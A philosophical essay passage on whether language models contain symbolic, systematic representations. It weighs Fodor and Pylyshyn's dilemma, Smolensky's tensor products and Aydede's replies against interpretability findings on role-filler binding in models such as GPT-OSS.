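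*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) distinguishes systematic behaviour from systematic representations, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument depends on the representations. The evidence about representations counts against the idea of labelled nodes. McCoy and colleagues could move "clever" from one noun to another inside GPT-OSS, which would be impossible if each sentence had its own unstructured node. On most tasks, their equation also predicted word-role pairings that they had left out when fitting it, which would be impossible if each pairing had its own node.

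### Constituents without separate pieces

Smolensky tried to escape the dilemma with tensor products. On his view, "cats" is a real constituent of the vector for "cats chase dogs" because unbinding recovers it, even though no separate group of units holds it.

Fodor and McLaughlin rejected this solution in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991). As Aydede explains in *Language of Thought* (1997), they argued that a constituent can affect what a system does only if it is physically present whenever the whole expression is. When a network holds the vector for the sentence, the vector for "cats" isn't active anywhere. So "cats" can't affect what the network does, and it would be "a miracle" if the network behaved as though it did. Fodor answered a later version of Smolensky's proposal in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997).

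Part of the objection is that such vectors represent structure without having any. Aydede replies with Gödel numbering, which codes expressions as whole numbers. Suppose the code for "cats" is 1 and the code for "dogs" is 3, and a sentence's code is 2 to the power of its subject's code times 3 to the power of its object's code. Then "cats chase dogs" is 2¹ × 3³ = 54, and "dogs chase cats" is 2³ × 3¹ = 24. The numeral 54 contains neither a 1 nor a 3, but a whole number can be factored into primes in only one way, so we can always recover the subject and the object. Aydede argues that such a code has genuine syntax, because nothing in the definition of a formal system requires an expression to physically contain its parts.

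Aydede finds no real argument in Fodor and McLaughlin's paper for the remaining, causal part of the objection. He treats it as an empirical claim that might be false, and describes an early experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers that tests it. One network compressed 250 short sentences into vectors, half of them active and half passive, all made from five names and five verbs. A second network learned to turn the vectors of 70 active sentences into those of their passive versions without unpacking them first. It then converted the other 55 active sentences correctly, which a table of memorised pairs couldn't have done. With so few words, however, the 70 training sentences almost certainly included every name in every position, so the new sentences only recombined pairings of name and position that the network had already seen.

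The edits to GPT-OSS are a stronger test because the researchers changed one constituent and left the others alone, and the answer changed as intended in 90.3% of cases. If something is a cause when changing it changes the effect, then these constituents are causes, so the empirical claim that only physically separate symbols can guide a process looks false.

A defender of Fodor and McLaughlin could still object that each edit alters every number in the vector, so the whole vector may be the cause and the constituent only a convenient way to describe the change. Similarly, replacing the 3 in 7 + 3 with a 4 changes the sum from 10 to 11, even though the number 10 does not contain a 3.

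The best answer to this would be to find a later part of the network that responds to one component and ignores the rest. Suppose the wind blows from the south-west on a railway wagon whose track runs north. The wind doesn't come in two pieces, but only its northward component moves the wagon, because the track prevents sideways movement. An attention head that picked up only the subject's filler would make that filler a cause in the same sense. McCoy and colleagues leave the search for such parts to future work. Researchers have found some elsewhere, such as the GPT-2 heads that respond to the position of a name along a direction close to the one that DAS found.

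Transformers also partly satisfy Fodor and McLaughlin's requirement, because a separate vector that carries "Thailand" is present whenever the model represents "Bob lives in Thailand". But the arrangement of the parts has no separate location, at least in GPT-OSS.

If the constituents have causal effects, the network seems to fit the definition of Classical, which is the other half of the dilemma. The philosopher Tim van Gelder denied this, arguing that Classical systems store constituents as separate pieces. Aydede maintains that any system with the right structure and processes has a "language of thought", however it stores the symbols.

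### Eliminate, implement or approximate

Eliminativism, in the sense that McCoy and colleagues use, is the view that theories of thought can drop symbols and describe network computation instead. They trace it to David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and James McClelland, and quote a 2010 paper by McClelland and others that calls symbolic theories "occasionally useful but often misleading". (Fodor and Pylyshyn use the same word for the more radical view that psychology needs no mental representations at all.)

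GPT-OSS did almost as well on its six tasks when it worked from the role-filler equation. This counts against the eliminativist view that symbolic theories are misleading, since a misleading theory should break down once researchers look inside a network. Other findings give eliminativists better support. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds final digits with something like a memorised table, and belief in a conclusion can sway a model's judgement of an argument. These findings limit how much a symbolic theory explains without making it misleading where it fits.

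Implementationalism is the opposite view, that a network can behave like a symbol system only by being one. McCoy and colleagues attribute it to Fodor and Pylyshyn and to Marcus. Someone can hold this view without opposing neural networks in general. In *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2001) complains that audiences mistook evidence against one kind of network for an attack on all of them.

In computer science, implementation requires an exact correspondence. A chip can run a Pascal program because each Pascal operation corresponds to some series of the chip's own operations. GPT-OSS falls short of this standard if the failed edits reflect the model and not errors in the equation. An implementationalist could reply that computers also consist of imprecise parts. Voltages in a memory chip drift, but the circuits keep pushing them back to one of two levels, so small errors don't build up. Networks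 would need a similar way to correct errors. Moving the weekday vector in an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B changed the output in steps, which hints at such a mechanism. But LLaMA-13b confused binding tags that were close together, as one would expect if nothing pushed them apart.

McCoy and colleagues favour limitivism, Smolensky's 1988 proposal that neural networks approach symbol systems in the limit but only approximate them in practice. McCoy and colleagues don't commit to a particular limit, but their candidates include unlimited training, unlimited computation, perfect numerical precision and zero noise. Leaving the limit open makes the view hard to refute, because any departure from exact symbols is consistent with it.

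Limitivism would make a testable prediction if it specified which limit it means, such as model size or amount of training. The evidence for these two is mixed. Swapping binding tags worked better in larger models, which fits a limit in size. But BERT's ability to infer an unfamiliar word's part of speech rose and then fell during training, so more training doesn't always bring a network closer to symbols.

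### Mixtures and fuzzy binding

In *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, Boleda (2025) doesn't see departures from exact symbols as a shortfall, because language itself is both regular and messy. "A student" always takes "is", but "a group of students" can take "is" or "are". In "the frightened child", "frightened" may be an adjective or a form of a verb, and sometimes it is impossible to tell which.

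Boleda argues that language models handle both the discrete and the graded sides of language because their parts can act almost like switches or vary smoothly. A common example is the sigmoid, a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Raising its input from 0 to 1 moves the output from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising the input from 5 to 6 moves it only from 0.993 to 0.998, so at high inputs the function acts almost like a switch that is already on.

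Boleda counts processing as "near-symbolic" when a small part of the network is causally involved in a single linguistic construction. In one translation network that predates transformers, changing a single neuron turned *las partes interesadas* ("the interested parties") into *los partidos interesados*, changing the gender throughout the phrase and replacing the noun with one that means political parties. Boleda concedes that the definition is fuzzy. It also depends on how concentrated a mechanism is rather than on whether it has constituents. A neuron for the past tense would count as near-symbolic even if it never combined with anything, while the role-filler pairs in GPT-OSS might not, because they are spread over whole vectors.

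Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues, in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* (2024), also argue that we don't have to choose between vectors and symbols. Vectors allow degrees, so "robin" can lie closer to "bird" than "penguin" does, and they can also encode trees, logic and programming languages. This is a good reason to think a vector system could do everything people do with concepts, but it doesn't show which of these encodings a trained network has learned.

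Raphaël Millière attacks the dilemma most directly. The summary of his talk at the Australian National University calls it a false dichotomy. On this account, attention lets transformers combine vectors through "fuzzy variable binding", so their representations have structure without being Classical. Dhayalkar also treats attention as approximate binding, and uses this to explain failures such as confusion between variables.

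The fuzziness comes from the attention weights, because a head retrieves a blend of items unless one match is much better than the rest. In long lists, models often answer with a neighbour of the right pair, which exact binding gives no reason to expect. If the mistakes were random instead, fuzzy binding would be hard to distinguish from a noisy implementation of exact binding. Millière therefore has the stronger argument about retrieval from long lists. Millière and Buckner are more cautious about the general case and leave open whether transformers implement a Classical architecture.

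### Built-in symbols and learned ones

Griffiths, McCoy and colleagues conclude that people's ability to combine ideas, produce new ones without limit and learn quickly no longer shows that the human mind is symbolic. These abilities are the classic evidence that people think in symbols, but neural networks can now do much the same. For example, about 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generates have a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data shares.

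This inference depends on what is inside the networks. If they succeed by developing their own symbols, their success shows that nobody has to build symbols in, but it doesn't show that the abilities don't need symbols. McCoy and colleagues draw the weaker conclusion, and the evidence on role-filler codes supports it better than the stronger one.

Even the weaker conclusion doesn't easily apply to children. Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates that people learn language from 10 to 100 million words, whereas large models train on trillions. The models' training text also comes from people who use grammar, logic and code, so symbols shaped that text even if nobody built them into the network.

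Griffiths and colleagues think symbols are still a good way to describe the problem a mind has to solve, such as working out who did what to whom. But they expect neural networks to give a more accurate account of the procedure that solves it. Someone could accept both claims and still find role-filler pairs in that procedure.

### What each side requires of a symbol

Much of the disagreement arises because people require different things of a symbol. The table lists five of these requirements, with a verdict on each based on the networks that researchers have studied.

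| Requirement | What it means | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Discreteness | A pattern is clearly one symbol or another | Met only approximately |
| Constituent structure | Complex patterns have meaningful parts that affect behaviour | Mostly met on simple, regular tasks |
| Indifference to content | The same operation applies whatever fills the slot | Partly met, depending on model and task |
| Arbitrary form | A symbol's form needn't resemble what it stands for | Mostly not met |
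| Meaning for the system | The pattern carries information, the system uses it, and it can be wrong | Information and use met, error rarely tested |

Symbols can be discrete even when the hardware that carries them is imperfect. Aydede borrows the philosopher John Haugeland's standard that a procedure for reading a symbol must be able to succeed completely, and must do so virtually every time. A printed A, for example, can be smudged and still be simply an A. Order tags come close to this standard at the ends of a list but miss it in the middle.

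The evidence is strongest for constituent structure, but the experiments cover only a small part of what Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* gives a common reading of their hypothesis, in which mental symbols can express at least as much as a natural language can. The experiments use short programs and sentences built from templates, which express far less.

Indifference to content requires that one operation cover every filler. A model that reacts to a change of wording may still be a symbol system. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that swapping a word for its synonym may change the course of a Classical computation, because a Classical process responds to the form of an expression. The role signal for ABA patterns met the one-operation requirement in Llama 3.1-8B, but only partly in Gemma 2-2B and Qwen 3-4B.

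Words have arbitrary forms, so "dog" looks no more like "wolf" than like "teapot", whereas a network's vectors for dog and wolf are usually similar. Piantadosi and colleagues count this similarity as an advantage, because distances between vectors can capture how typical or similar things are. But if symbols must have arbitrary forms, these vectors would not be symbols even if they passed all five tests of a variable perfectly. Binding tags come closest to being arbitrary, since a tag contains no information about the person or country it is attached to, but even they reflect the order of mention.

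A pattern can get at least some of its meaning from how a system uses it. Piantadosi and colleagues use fractions as an example. A computer can store a half as (1, 2) and a third as (1, 3), and add them by the rule (a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd), which gives (5, 6). The first number in each pair is the numerator only because of the rules for adding and multiplying. Similarly, a tag means "second pair" because of how attention matches it with other tags.

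Millière and Buckner also require that a representation be capable of being wrong. If bees sometimes trigger a frog's fly detector, we could say either that the detector is mistaken or that it correctly detects "fly or bee". Calling it a mistake requires a reason to think the detector is for flies. For a network, that reason might be that training selected the pattern because it helped track some feature.

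Researchers can test whether a model's mistake comes from a pattern that misrepresents the input. If a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, they can check whether a probe classifies the subject as plural, change the vector to singular, and see whether the model then writes the correct verb. Work on binding rarely includes this kind of test, though strengthening the directions that encode location in image models did correct some wrong answers. These experiments don't address whether the pattern for Thailand refers to the actual country.

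### When the choice of word changes a prediction

Calling these patterns symbols often makes no difference to what we expect a network to do. Van Gelder and Aydede could agree on every connection in a network and every answer it gives, and still disagree about whether it has a language of thought. Similarly, someone who calls the patterns in GPT-OSS symbols and someone who calls them role-filler codes should expect the same result from moving "clever".

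Calling a pattern a symbol matters when the label implies a prediction about untested cases. If "hedgehog" is one symbol that can go into any slot, a model trained on sentences where it appears only as a subject should handle it as an object straight away. If training instead produces a separate code for each familiar pairing of word and role, the model should fail until its training includes enough examples of "hedgehog" as an object. Intermediate views predict partial success, such as on words that resemble others already used in both positions.

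As a list grows, exact binding should fail suddenly when the slots run out, whereas fuzzy binding should fail gradually. The studies of long lists fit gradual failure better.

Limitivists and Boleda could partly settle their disagreement by replacing a model's vectors with exact role-filler codes and testing how well the model then handles ordinary prose. If the vectors' departures from exact symbols are noise, the model should do at least as well as before. If those departures encode vague and idiomatic meaning, as Boleda's account implies and McCoy and colleagues also suspect, the model should get worse at idioms and borderline categories while its performance on arithmetic and syllogisms hardly changes.
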